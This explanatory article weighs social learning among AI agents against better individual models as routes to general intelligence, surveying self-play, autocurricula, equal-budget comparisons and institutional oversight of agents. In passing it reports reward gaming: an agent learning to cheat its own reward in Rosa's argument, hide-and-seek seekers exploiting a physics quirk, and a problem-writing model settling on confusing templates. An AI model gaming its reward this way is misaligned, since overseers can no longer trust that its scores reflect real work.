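# Social learning among AI agents versus better individual models: which matters more for general intelligence

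## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do any task people can routinely do. Most work towards it improves one system at a time, with a better network design, more training data or a bigger computer. Some researchers think this leaves out the most important factor, learning from others. They point out that people developed antibiotics and suspension bridges by learning from one another and building on what earlier generations left, rather than by each being clever enough to invent them. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey of this line of work, proposes building artificial brains that learn from and teach one another, as well as building bigger ones. Other researchers reply that a group can do only what its members are able to learn, so the individual learner is the deciding factor. Still others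 doubt that social learning and individual ability can be separated.

### Learning alone and learning from others

A learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a maze, a game or a folder of code, and improves from the results. In reinforcement learning, the method behind many game-playing programs, the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. A language-model agent (a language model with access to tools) can also improve within a single task, without further training, by running a command, reading the error and trying something else.

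Individual learning is learning from one's own trials. Someone who bakes a dense loaf and gets a better one the next week by adding more water has learned individually, while someone who watches a neighbour bake or follows the neighbour's recipe has learned socially. Biologists make much the same distinction. *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information in wild jays* defines social learning as any change of behaviour that follows from observing another animal, interacting with it, or encountering its products. Products matter a great deal for AI because most of what one program can learn from another comes as a file.

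*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes both individual and social learning. Five copies of a language model had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each agent could test each function at only eight points. In one condition, the agents worked in isolation and fitted formulas to their own measurements, which is individual learning. In the other, they also had a shared message board, which nobody told them to use. Some models began posting their measurements, and agents then fitted their formulas to data that others had collected, which is social learning. The average score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.629 alone to 0.943 with the board, where 1 is perfect and always answering zero earns about 0.5. However, only three of the 13 models gained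 much, and several never posted anything.

The boundary between social learning and individual models is blurred, because both sides of the comparison start with models that have learned from people. Before it meets any other agent, a language model has already trained on an enormous quantity of text that people wrote. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that human cultural evolution generated the data on which the most capable algorithms trained. An "individual" language model is therefore individual only in the sense that it is not learning from other AI agents.

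### Where the knowledge sits

How an agent can pass on what it has learned depends on where that knowledge is stored. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three places where a language-model agent can store knowledge.

The weights are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the neural network. Training stores knowledge in them and gives the model its general competence, but they stay fixed once training ends. Changing them takes a lot of computation and can make the model forget other things. Knowledge in the weights is also often less transparent and harder to edit safely than knowledge kept outside the model, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey of memory methods. The working context is the text in front of the model during a task. The model can use new information there at once, but long contexts take a lot of computation to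 process, models tend to neglect the middle of them, and the contents do not carry over to the next task. An outside store is a file, database or code library that the agent searches when it needs something. It is easy to update and to trace to a source, but searching it slows answers and sometimes returns irrelevant material.

Knowledge stored outside a model's weights is easy to share, since a second agent only has to read it. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) uses skill files, which are written procedures that an agent consults while solving a task. Agents can copy, revise and share these files without changing any model's weights.

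An agent can share what is in its working context only by expressing it as a message or as behaviour that others can observe. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied the behavioural route with reinforcement-learning agents in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. Each new agent shares an environment with the best agent of the previous generation, which repeats its final attempt. The new agent sees its predecessor less and less often, and must act alone by its own last attempt. The weights never change in this set-up, and all the learning happens in a memory that lasts for one episode. Cook and colleagues also ran a slower version, in which each generation trains new weights from a random start with its predecessor in view.

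A program can copy a model's weights exactly, which no animal can do with what it has learned. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, adds that thousands of identical copies can study different data and pool what they learned by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But averaging can lose some of what the copies learned. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), two copies of a model were trained separately on different facts, and each could recall about 56% of its own. After averaging, the merged model recalled about 25%. Averaging small changes frequently probably avoids most of this loss, and large training runs ordinarily spread over many chips this way. It is then hard to say whether the copies are learning from one another or are one learner reading many books at once. People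 in this debate mostly count them as one learner.

### What makes one agent better

Individual ability means how well an agent performs alone. In arguments about AI progress, people often use "better architecture" to mean everything that raises this ability, which conflates several different things.

Architecture in the strict sense is the network's parts and how they connect. The best-known change of architecture in language modelling is the move from the LSTM, a network that processes text in order and carries forward a running summary, to the Transformer of 2017, which can use any earlier word directly. Size, the number of weights in the network, and compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, are separate from architecture. Data is what the network trains on. Training method covers everything else about how the network is trained, including how to divide a fixed amount of computation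 between a larger network and more text.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual algorithmic improvements contributed. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms, in both architecture and training method, let language models in 2023 reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computation needed in 2012. The raw computation used for training grew by a factor of roughly ten million over about a decade. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with one improvement removed at a time and found that most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two.

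The large gains depended on scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. In an extrapolation to 2023 training budgets, the move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between network size and data together made up 88% of the gain that could be reconstructed, on a logarithmic scale. The second of these is a change in training method, not architecture. The networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. Still, the dependence on scale makes it hard to credit architecture alone, because much of the Transformer's advantage appears only with large amounts of computation.

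A model can also do better without any change to its weights if it gets more computation while answering. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Because a single agent can improve this way, a group that outperforms it while using many times as many tokens may owe its advantage to the extra computation.

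### Three things called "social"

Research on groups of AI agents mixes at least three activities, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

Sharing knowledge across times or places is the activity closest to human culture. One agent has been somewhere or tried something that another has not, and the second starts from what the first found. Cook's generations and Jha's skill files are both examples. Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows in this way until no individual could have worked it out alone.

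Talking while solving one task is different from building up knowledge over generations. Typically, several copies of a model receive the same question, exchange draft answers and settle on one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if every agent begins with the same information, exchanging messages cannot add any information about the answer. The agents may still do better, since a real model rarely extracts everything from a question at the first attempt, but then talking is only one of several ways of using more computation. A debate that fails to help is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can build up knowledge over generations. The agents on Eichhorn's message board also exchanged messages, but they held different measurements of the same functions, so they had information to share.

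Agents can learn a lot by competing, even if they pass no knowledge to each other, because each rival changes the problem the others face. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that a beginner who trains against a grandmaster never wins, and so never receives a reward to learn from. Training against copies of itself gives the beginner an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. Programs have reached expert level in several games with methods of this kind. But in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of useful strategies narrows as the players improve, so new challenges can run out. Success in such games shows that other agents can be a source of useful experience, but not that agents can hand down knowledge.

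The usual labels do not help much here. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model groups, classifies them by whether the agents' goals agree or conflict, and it counts debate as competition because the agents attack one another's reasoning. Under the distinction above, debate is talk, since the debaters share the goal of finding the right answer and usually work from the same question.

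### Equal budgets

Suppose five agents get 100 trials each and share their results, while one agent working alone gets 100 trials. The group does better, as expected, because it has had 500 trials in total. An equal-budget comparison gives the lone agent 500 trials as well.

A toy case shows how much this can matter. A prize lies in one of a thousand closed boxes, and an agent opens one box per trial, never the same box twice.

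| Who searches | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|
| One agent, 100 trials | 10% |
| Five agents, 100 trials each, no communication | 41% |
| Five agents, 100 trials each, sharing which boxes are empty | 50% |
| One agent, 500 trials | 50% |

Sharing gives a group of agents a nine-percentage-point advantage over a group that doesn't share, because it stops agents from opening boxes that others have already tried. It gives no advantage over a single agent with the same total number of trials. Comparing the sharing group only with the 100-trial agent would make social learning appear to produce a fivefold gain.

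In real tasks, unlike with the boxes, each trial can teach something about where to look next, which can favour either the lone learner or the group. A lone learner may settle early on a mediocre habit and repeat it for its remaining 400 trials, while a newcomer who has seen the habit might try something else. Cook and colleagues found a case like this in a task of memorising a sequence of digits. Agents that had learned from just one earlier generation beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations combined. Their formal criterion for success is this comparison, written as an inequality between returns. A group can also do worse than a lone learner, because messages drop detail, everyone may copy the first decent find, and 100 trials may be too few for any member to learn how to search well.

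Published studies often don't compare a group with a single agent that has the same total resources. In Eichhorn's experiment, each isolated agent had eight measurements per function, while five agents sharing a board could pool 40. The gains show that some models can use pooled data, but not whether five agents would beat one that made all 40 measurements itself. They might not, since two OpenAI models that gained clearly from the board at 8 and 16 measurements per agent lost most of that advantage at 32.

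Groups that discuss a single question have a worse record. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which the group had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the lead vanished or reversed when the single model also got several attempts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and groups using the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts, and found that single agents could match or beat groups.

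An equal comparison requires choosing which resources to equalise. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), pairs of agents produce new pairs and share experience across branches. The rival method produces one new agent per round, so it runs for twice as many rounds. That equalises the number of agents, though not necessarily the tokens they use. Jha and colleagues count every token, including those spent on discovering a skill that others later copy, and they compare agents that can see one another with the same number of agents that cannot. They call a group efficient if it gets more performance per token, and effective only if it beats the independent learners when both use the same total number of tokens. A group that stops searching early, for instance, may be efficient without being effective. A full accounting for language models would also include money and elapsed time. Elapsed time favours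 groups most, because five agents working in parallel can finish 500 trials in a fifth of the time one agent would need, and a test that equalises only trials does not measure this advantage.

The answer affects forecasts of AI progress. If the individual learner matters most, forecasters can focus on training compute and each new model's results. If shared knowledge matters most, abilities could keep growing between releases as more agents join and add to what they share. The answer also affects oversight, much of which consists of testing a single model before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take seriously the possibility that general ability will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and note that most safety methods assume one powerful system. Goemans and colleagues would keep the tests of single models but add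 oversight of the systems, companies and agents around them, partly because wide deployment can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from the model itself.

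## The case that social learning matters more

Tomašev and colleagues treat general ability spread across many agents as a possibility to prepare for. Other researchers expect it, because they think a learner on its own runs out of things to learn, whereas agents in a group keep giving one another new problems and can pass on what they find. One of them is Marek Rosa, who runs the AI company GoodAI. In *What are the differences between centralized learning (in monolithic systems) and decentralized learning* (2022), he says he thinks a single system with one objective improves only up to some threshold. Further progress then needs many agents with objectives of their own, and he sees no upper bound on what they can learn. He calls these intuitions that still need experiments. He also asks whether one large system could simulate the many agents. If it could, much of the contrast between the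 two approaches would disappear.

### Agents that set one another's problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) starts from a solitaire version of Go. One player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. If a second player puts down a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

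Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a wide range of complex environments. On that definition, an agent can become no more intelligent than its environments demand, so researchers who train agents alone must keep designing new environments. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". In their account, evolution needed no designer because each species changes the conditions that others must adapt to. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms came to depend on it.

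In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that someone has arranged to guide learning. An autocurriculum is a sequence that agents produce themselves by adapting to one another. Suppose Anna has learned the best reply to Ben's way of playing. Ben starts losing, so he changes how he plays, and Anna's reply stops working. She has to find another, which will push Ben to change again. Both try new behaviour without deciding to experiment, because each pursues reward and the most rewarding behaviour keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". An agent alone in an unchanging world faces a conflict between exploring and exploiting, because testing an untried action means giving up the reward from the best known one.

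Cooperation creates new problems too. People who share a fishery each gain by catching more, until the stock collapses, and nobody can prevent this by holding back alone. The group can punish overfishing, but punishers lose something by doing it, so everyone would rather leave it to others. This is another problem of the same kind, and solving it tends to create yet another.

Leibo and colleagues accept that these sequences may lead nowhere. Rock-paper-scissors players can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back for ever, and programs that learn by playing themselves can fall into the same kind of loop if they forget how to beat their older versions. Successful programs therefore train against many past versions as well as the latest. Leibo and colleagues also point out that competition drives the evolution of other animals, which have not built up a technology like ours. They think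 humans differ in having an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets solutions accumulate. The best-known evidence from AI bears only on the first part of their argument, that competition supplies new problems, and not on the second, that cultural transmission preserves the solutions.

### Hide-and-seek

Much of that evidence comes from an OpenAI experiment. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two small teams in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point when none was visible to a seeker and lost one otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team got a reward for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

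At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the shelters and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there during the preparation time. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

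Baker and colleagues also trained agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching states they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the reward depended only on box positions, but substantially less when it depended on everything an agent could observe. The competing teams, by contrast, discovered that boxes mattered without a reward that singled boxes out.

The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. On three of five new tests with the same objects, agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than both agents starting from scratch and agents trained with curiosity rewards. On a shelter-building test, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders had built shelters for millions of games. Baker and colleagues also expected no further stages, because the game allows a limited number of strategies.

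It is also unclear how social the experiment was. In all the reported runs, every agent used the same network weights, so by the usual count they were a single learner. Versions with separate weights went through the same six stages but needed more games. The opposed goals therefore seem to have mattered more than having many distinct learners. The amount of computation also mattered a lot. When each training update used a quarter of the usual experience, the agents never reached the fourth stage.

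### From absorbing data to producing it

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, later restated the argument in terms of data. Learning systems become more capable as their training sets grow, but those sets record what people already know. An algorithm that had read everything written before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. As models use up text faster than people write it, the bottleneck moves from absorbing data to producing new data.

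A reinforcement-learning agent can generate its own data indefinitely by acting in a simulator, but in a small, unchanging world it soon settles into taking the same actions in the same situations, and its experience stops containing anything new. In larger worlds, the useful behaviours may be so complex that an agent would almost never find one by chance, and training cannot strengthen what the agent never does. Researchers can add a reward for curiosity, but the agent must then split its effort between exploring and improving, and someone still has to choose which direction it explores. Similarly, when language models train on their own output, each round tends to drop the rarer kinds of text, so the next round has less to learn from.

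Other agents help because they are part of the environment and change as they learn. In a crowded population, individuals do better if they find a resource that others have neglected. Malthusian reinforcement learning copies this by letting successful groups of agents grow, so that crowding pushes them out of mediocre strategies. In an arms race, faster cheetahs lead to faster gazelles, which lead to faster cheetahs. Similarly, a program that trains against copies of itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves. In groups with lasting relationships, individuals gain by predicting one another, which rewards cheating, then detecting cheats, then evading detection. With language, a group can store more than one brain can hold and change its behaviour much faster than genes change, which is how human culture accumulates.

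Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that AI had reproduced little of this. They write that the multi-agent algorithms of the time still failed at "compounding innovation", in which innovations keep building on earlier ones. Learning usually converged to a fixed state or a repeating cycle. Agents did learn readily from one another, for instance by following a better-informed agent through a maze, but this kind of imitation adds no behaviour beyond what the examples contain. It can even reduce innovation, because if inventing takes more effort than copying, copiers do better than inventors, and after a while there is less worth copying. Researchers had tried each of the mechanisms separately, with only partial success. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that a system combining all of them is more likely to work, but nobody had built one.

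### Why two-player games run out

Arms races have produced the most impressive results of these mechanisms but also have the clearest limit. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied how the range of strategies changes with skill in two-player games of pure conflict. Some strategies are stronger than others, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Other strategies beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues expect a diagram of a game's strategies to look like a spinning top if its height shows skill and its width shows how many strategies circle at each level. It is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, very wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top. They found this shape in the nine real games they analyzed.

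They also proved that the middle can be enormous. If each player can pass n bits of information to the other through ordinary moves before the result is settled, the game contains about 2ⁿ strategies that can have any pattern of wins and losses against one another. Each strategy can use its early moves to identify itself, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. Hardly any human would play them, but a learning program could spend a very long time moving among weak strategies like these.

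A trainer can avoid this problem by keeping a population of earlier strategies and accepting a newcomer only if it beats all of them. In a simplified model where every strategy on one level beats every strategy on the levels below, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this always makes progress if the population has at least as many strategies as the lowest level it occupies. Once the population contains every strategy on that level, a newcomer that beats them all must come from a higher level. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached champion level at the video game StarCraft II, trained against several pools of opponents for similar reasons.

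A variety of opponents is most useful at middle levels of skill, since few styles of play are left near the highest level. Leibo and colleagues had been more hopeful about games as large as Go and chess, noting that AlphaZero kept finding new openings and discarding old ones during training. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues instead conclude that innovation can probably compound only outside two-player games of pure conflict. This weakens the evidence for their own view, because hide-and-seek and most of the famous successes were contests between two sides with opposed rewards. Success in such games is little evidence that learning would continue in richer societies.

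### New data without a society

Another reply is that new data is the bottleneck, but producing it doesn't require a society. Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). They judge that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" (quoted in VentureBeat, *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*). Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues would agree with that, but Silver and Sutton's solution is for each agent to generate better data from its own experience as it gets stronger.

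Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a small system along these lines, in which one language model both writes tasks and solves them. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees part of this and must work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or finding an input that gives a stated output. Python then checks the answer. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0. The proposer therefore earns the most by writing tasks that the solver gets right only occasionally.

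With no human-written exercises at this stage, a model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 points on mathematics tests, and a version trained more heavily on code gained 15.2. Averaged over coding and mathematics, the system beat earlier models that had practised on tasks curated by experts, though the underlying model had already trained on human text. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2, so how much a learner gains from its own experience depends partly on how good it was at the start.

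Results are worse when nothing outside the model checks the tasks. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them. The problem writer gets the highest reward when the solver's repeated answers to a problem disagree. It settled on a few templates that reliably confused the solver, and nearly all of this narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. After five rounds, a model with 8 billion weights averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 38.9% before this training. A model half that size improved more, from 30.1% to 38.3%.

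Dineen and colleagues think games escape this problem because of their rules, which mean that a chess player has to play well to remain hard to beat. A question, however, can be confusing without being difficult in any useful way. They therefore barred the proposer from using a random selection of words and word fragments, changed for every batch, so that it could not rely on fixed phrases. With a quarter of the vocabulary forbidden, the larger model reached 43.8%. The smaller model ended up below the ordinary version under the same restriction, but gained a point when only 15% was forbidden.

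Other researchers have seen the same narrowing. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, trained two mathematics models on their own selected answers. By the third round, one had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or made them worse. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), generated problems can look varied while exercising the same reasoning skills. Checkable answers do not prevent this loss of variety. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the outputs of models trained by Zhao's method also became steadily less varied. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that training was stable only when a filter decided which generated tasks could enter it. A strict filter kept training stable under every reward they tried, including one with no access to correct answers.

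These experiments support Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' claim that learners tend to narrow when they generate their own data, but they do not show that the solution has to be social. A Python interpreter, a filter on tasks and a random ban on words all helped without involving another learner. Other agents might help too, but copies of one model with no outside check could easily narrow together. Dineen and colleagues cite studies in which populations of language models became more alike over generations.

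The case for social learning is stronger where no program can check the answers. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research and found it concentrated in checkable areas such as code and mathematics, with little on tasks like creative writing or proposing scientific hypotheses. In those areas, critics, colleagues and rivals do much of the judging of human work, but AI agents can't yet do this reliably. Yu and colleagues asked nine models to choose the better of two answers when length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them, and the models averaged 36% to 54% correct. With written criteria, they averaged 64% to 84%.

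### Earlier leaps as new social units

A broader version of the social case rests on history. In August 2026, Axios reported that leading AI developers believe they have reached the singularity, the point at which machines begin to speed up their own evolution (*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the usual picture of the singularity, one great mind improving itself, "almost certainly wrong".

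Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a larger social unit of thought rather than better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then made cumulative culture possible, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than any one person's involvement. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and Evans and colleagues say the system was more intelligent than he was. They see language models as the next step, because the models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. They expect the leap after that to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

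Some theories suggest that group life and individual ability developed together for a long time. Leibo and colleagues describe a theory in which competition within groups raised individual intelligence until anatomy prevented brains from growing further. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think social learning may help explain larger brains as well as better technology. If so, the phrase "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware" describes writing and law much better than it describes the earlier steps.

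The limit on brain size also weakens the analogy between humans and AI. Brains need energy and have to fit inside a skull, and evolution could not easily remove those limits. Our ancestors got around them by storing knowledge in language and spreading it across many people. AI developers can train a larger network if they can pay for the chips and electricity. Part of the pressure that made our ancestors rely on one another is therefore weaker for AI, although a shortage of new data could take its place.

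Evolution has also produced larger units whose members became simpler. Ants and other highly social insects have specialised castes with smaller brains, and cells in a body cannot survive alone. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that clever members are harder for the whole to control, and they think the simplification probably limits how much new data such units can generate. They treat human culture as an exception, since people move between groups and keep their general abilities. A society of AI agents could resemble either case, and we can't tell which from biological history.

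Finally, even if human intelligence was a social achievement, the next advance need not be. Evans and colleagues describe language models as inheriting human culture through training, which a single model can do from text, without other agents. Their essay offers a historical interpretation and cites research on reasoning models' internal debates, but it contains no test of whether societies of agents learn more than one better model would.

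### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. Their example of the current approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents.

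Their alternative, "institutional alignment", relies on roles and rules, with people holding some of the roles. A courtroom works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined duties, whoever fills those positions. Similarly, an agent's identity would matter less than whether it carried out its role properly. Agents would also check one another. An AI at a labour department might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and an AI working for the courts might examine whether an executive-branch risk assessment met constitutional standards.

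Rosa had suggested that groups have a similar advantage, because an agent that learns to cheat its own reward still cannot control what other agents think its objectives should be. Both ideas assume that the checkers are competent and fail in different ways from the agents they check. An auditor built from the same model as the system it audits might share its blind spots, and a court with clear rules still needs a judge who can follow the argument. Good institutions therefore depend partly on individual ability. They also need upkeep, which raises the same problem as Leibo and colleagues' fishery. Every member gains from honest auditing but would prefer that somebody else did the work, and auditors need auditing too. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, this endless regress is useful because it keeps giving agents new problems, but for anyone who depends on the audit, it is a weakness that the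 designers would have to deal with.

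## The case that the individual learner matters more

Some researchers argue that each learner's ability limits what a society can do, because a group can pass on only what its members can learn. Courts and audit offices likewise depend on the ability of the people in them.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines a device that copies skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another. An imaginary reader replies that the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra, even in a million years, and that human success needed both communication and intelligent individuals. Yudkowsky leans further towards the individual, because he thinks no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output.

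### Apes raised among people

The bonobo Kanzi is a real case that comes fairly close to this thought experiment. He grew up among researchers and as an infant began picking up the symbols they were trying to teach his mother. According to Smithsonian Magazine, every room of the centre where he lived had a keyboard with more than 300 symbols for English words, and he became famous for understanding spoken English. In remarks that Issawiki's *Kanzi* collects, Yudkowsky (who calls him a chimpanzee) grants that Kanzi absorbed some capacity for abstraction and became a lot smarter than his peers in some ways. But Kanzi never did any science of his own. Yudkowsky's explanation is that becoming human takes more and deeper "neural algorithms" than imitation can transmit.

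But upbringing made a large difference. An account on the National Humanities Center website (2011) compares bonobos that had close human care from two months to five years of age with others that stayed with a bonobo called Matata. Those in human care began to understand and use human language without formal teaching, and took up many human customs. So apes can acquire some language and culture, but they stop at a point that most children pass easily.

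It is also unclear which ability the apes lack. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, from social skills, such as reading emotions, and from cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. On this account, chimpanzees are good at remembering and at reading one another, but seriously lack cultural skills. No animal besides humans has even a simple forerunner of language, including parrots, which can pronounce words. If this is right, the decisive human advantage was a talent for social learning in the individual brain, which both sides of the debate can cite as support.

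The ape argument shows only that culture needs learners above some threshold of ability. Language models already read, write and follow instructions, which puts them well past the point where Kanzi stopped. Evidence from apes therefore can't settle whether further individual ability matters more for AI than further sharing.

### More minds or better minds

Yudkowsky thinks individual ability still matters more above the threshold. If someone splits a computer processor into ten parts that can exchange only a little information, the parts together can do no better than the original on any problem and will do much worse on many. He suspects the same is true of researchers, and that having ten times as many people with brains a fifth of the size would probably be a net loss on most intellectual problems. He also suspects that quadrupling the size of everyone's brain would help more than hiring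 four times as many people. He admits in a footnote to "considerable handwaving". Given a fixed amount of computing power, he would use it to build faster, larger or better-designed minds before building more of them.

One of his examples is the chess match between Garry Kasparov and "the World", in which tens of thousands of people voted over the internet on each move. Kasparov won, but the match compared an expert who had studied the discoveries of generations of earlier players with a crowd that had a poor way of combining its opinions.

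Rosa's question was whether one large system could simulate many agents. By the processor argument, which only partly settles the question, it could do so by running each agent in turn. The best possible single program is therefore at least as good as the best possible group on the same hardware, but training may not find that program. Cook's lone agents could in principle have learned whatever the line of generations learned, but they did worse.

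Yudkowsky also argues from the size of the human brain, which uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Better mental algorithms would have let our ancestors do the same thinking with smaller brains that used less energy. Their brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the benefits of extra thinking must have kept outweighing the energy it used. This is good evidence that evolution favored better brains, but not that it favored solitary thinking, because a growing stock of useful knowledge would also favor brains that could absorb more of it.

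### Learners that can be copied

Several human limits besides brain size matter less for software. A reader commenting on a debate about AI progress between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) notes that people become less adaptable with age, need sleep, think slowly, die, and cannot run several copies of themselves. An AI might escape these limits or reproduce the advantages of a civilisation inside a single mind.

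Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked out a more exact version of the argument in response to the Cultural Brain Hypothesis. This is a model of human evolution by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues in which a brain's energy use rises faster than its size. Suppose a species needs 100 discoveries, and a brain with capacity n uses n² units of energy. One brain that made all the discoveries would use 10,000 units. If a hundred brains each made one discovery, and one more unit of capacity were enough to learn everybody else's, each brain would use 4 units and all of them together 400, so sharing would take far less energy.

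Shah assumes that the cost of software rises only in proportion to its size. One model that makes all 100 discoveries then costs 100, while a hundred models that each spend an extra unit on learning from the others cost 200, so the sharing adds cost without any benefit. The developer can also make as many copies of the single model as it likes without teaching them. A new model can even train on complete logs of what thousands of agents saw and did, whereas people have to compress their experience into words.

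The assumption about computation is doubtful. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a network with twice as many weights should also train on about twice as much text, which quadruples the computation, following the same square law as in the example of the brains. Two half-size models that each read half the text would together need half as much computation as the large one. If they could combine what they learned without loss, sharing would be worthwhile again. In practice, combining them is hard, as the failed merger in *In-Cell Learning* showed, and a smaller network also learns less from each page.

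Shah's conclusion was also narrower than it may sound. In the thread under Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate, he explains that he was answering one specific argument, and that he expects AI to need social learning in practice because that is how it can use the knowledge people already have. His case for individual learning applies to progress beyond that knowledge, when there is nobody more knowledgeable to copy.

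Easy copying could also make groups more productive. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of "mutually telepathic Einsteins" and suggests that humans may have realised only a small fraction of what communication can do. Copying also works only within one organisation. Agents at rival companies cannot read one another's weights or logs, so they have to learn from one another through messages and published files, much as people do.

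### The record of single models

Progress in single models is the most concrete evidence that the individual learner matters more. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, while those of early 2023 could answer questions fluently. Two newer tests show that models have kept improving quickly.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and the best model at the time got 8% right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

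ARC-AGI-3 tests individual learning more directly. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79%.

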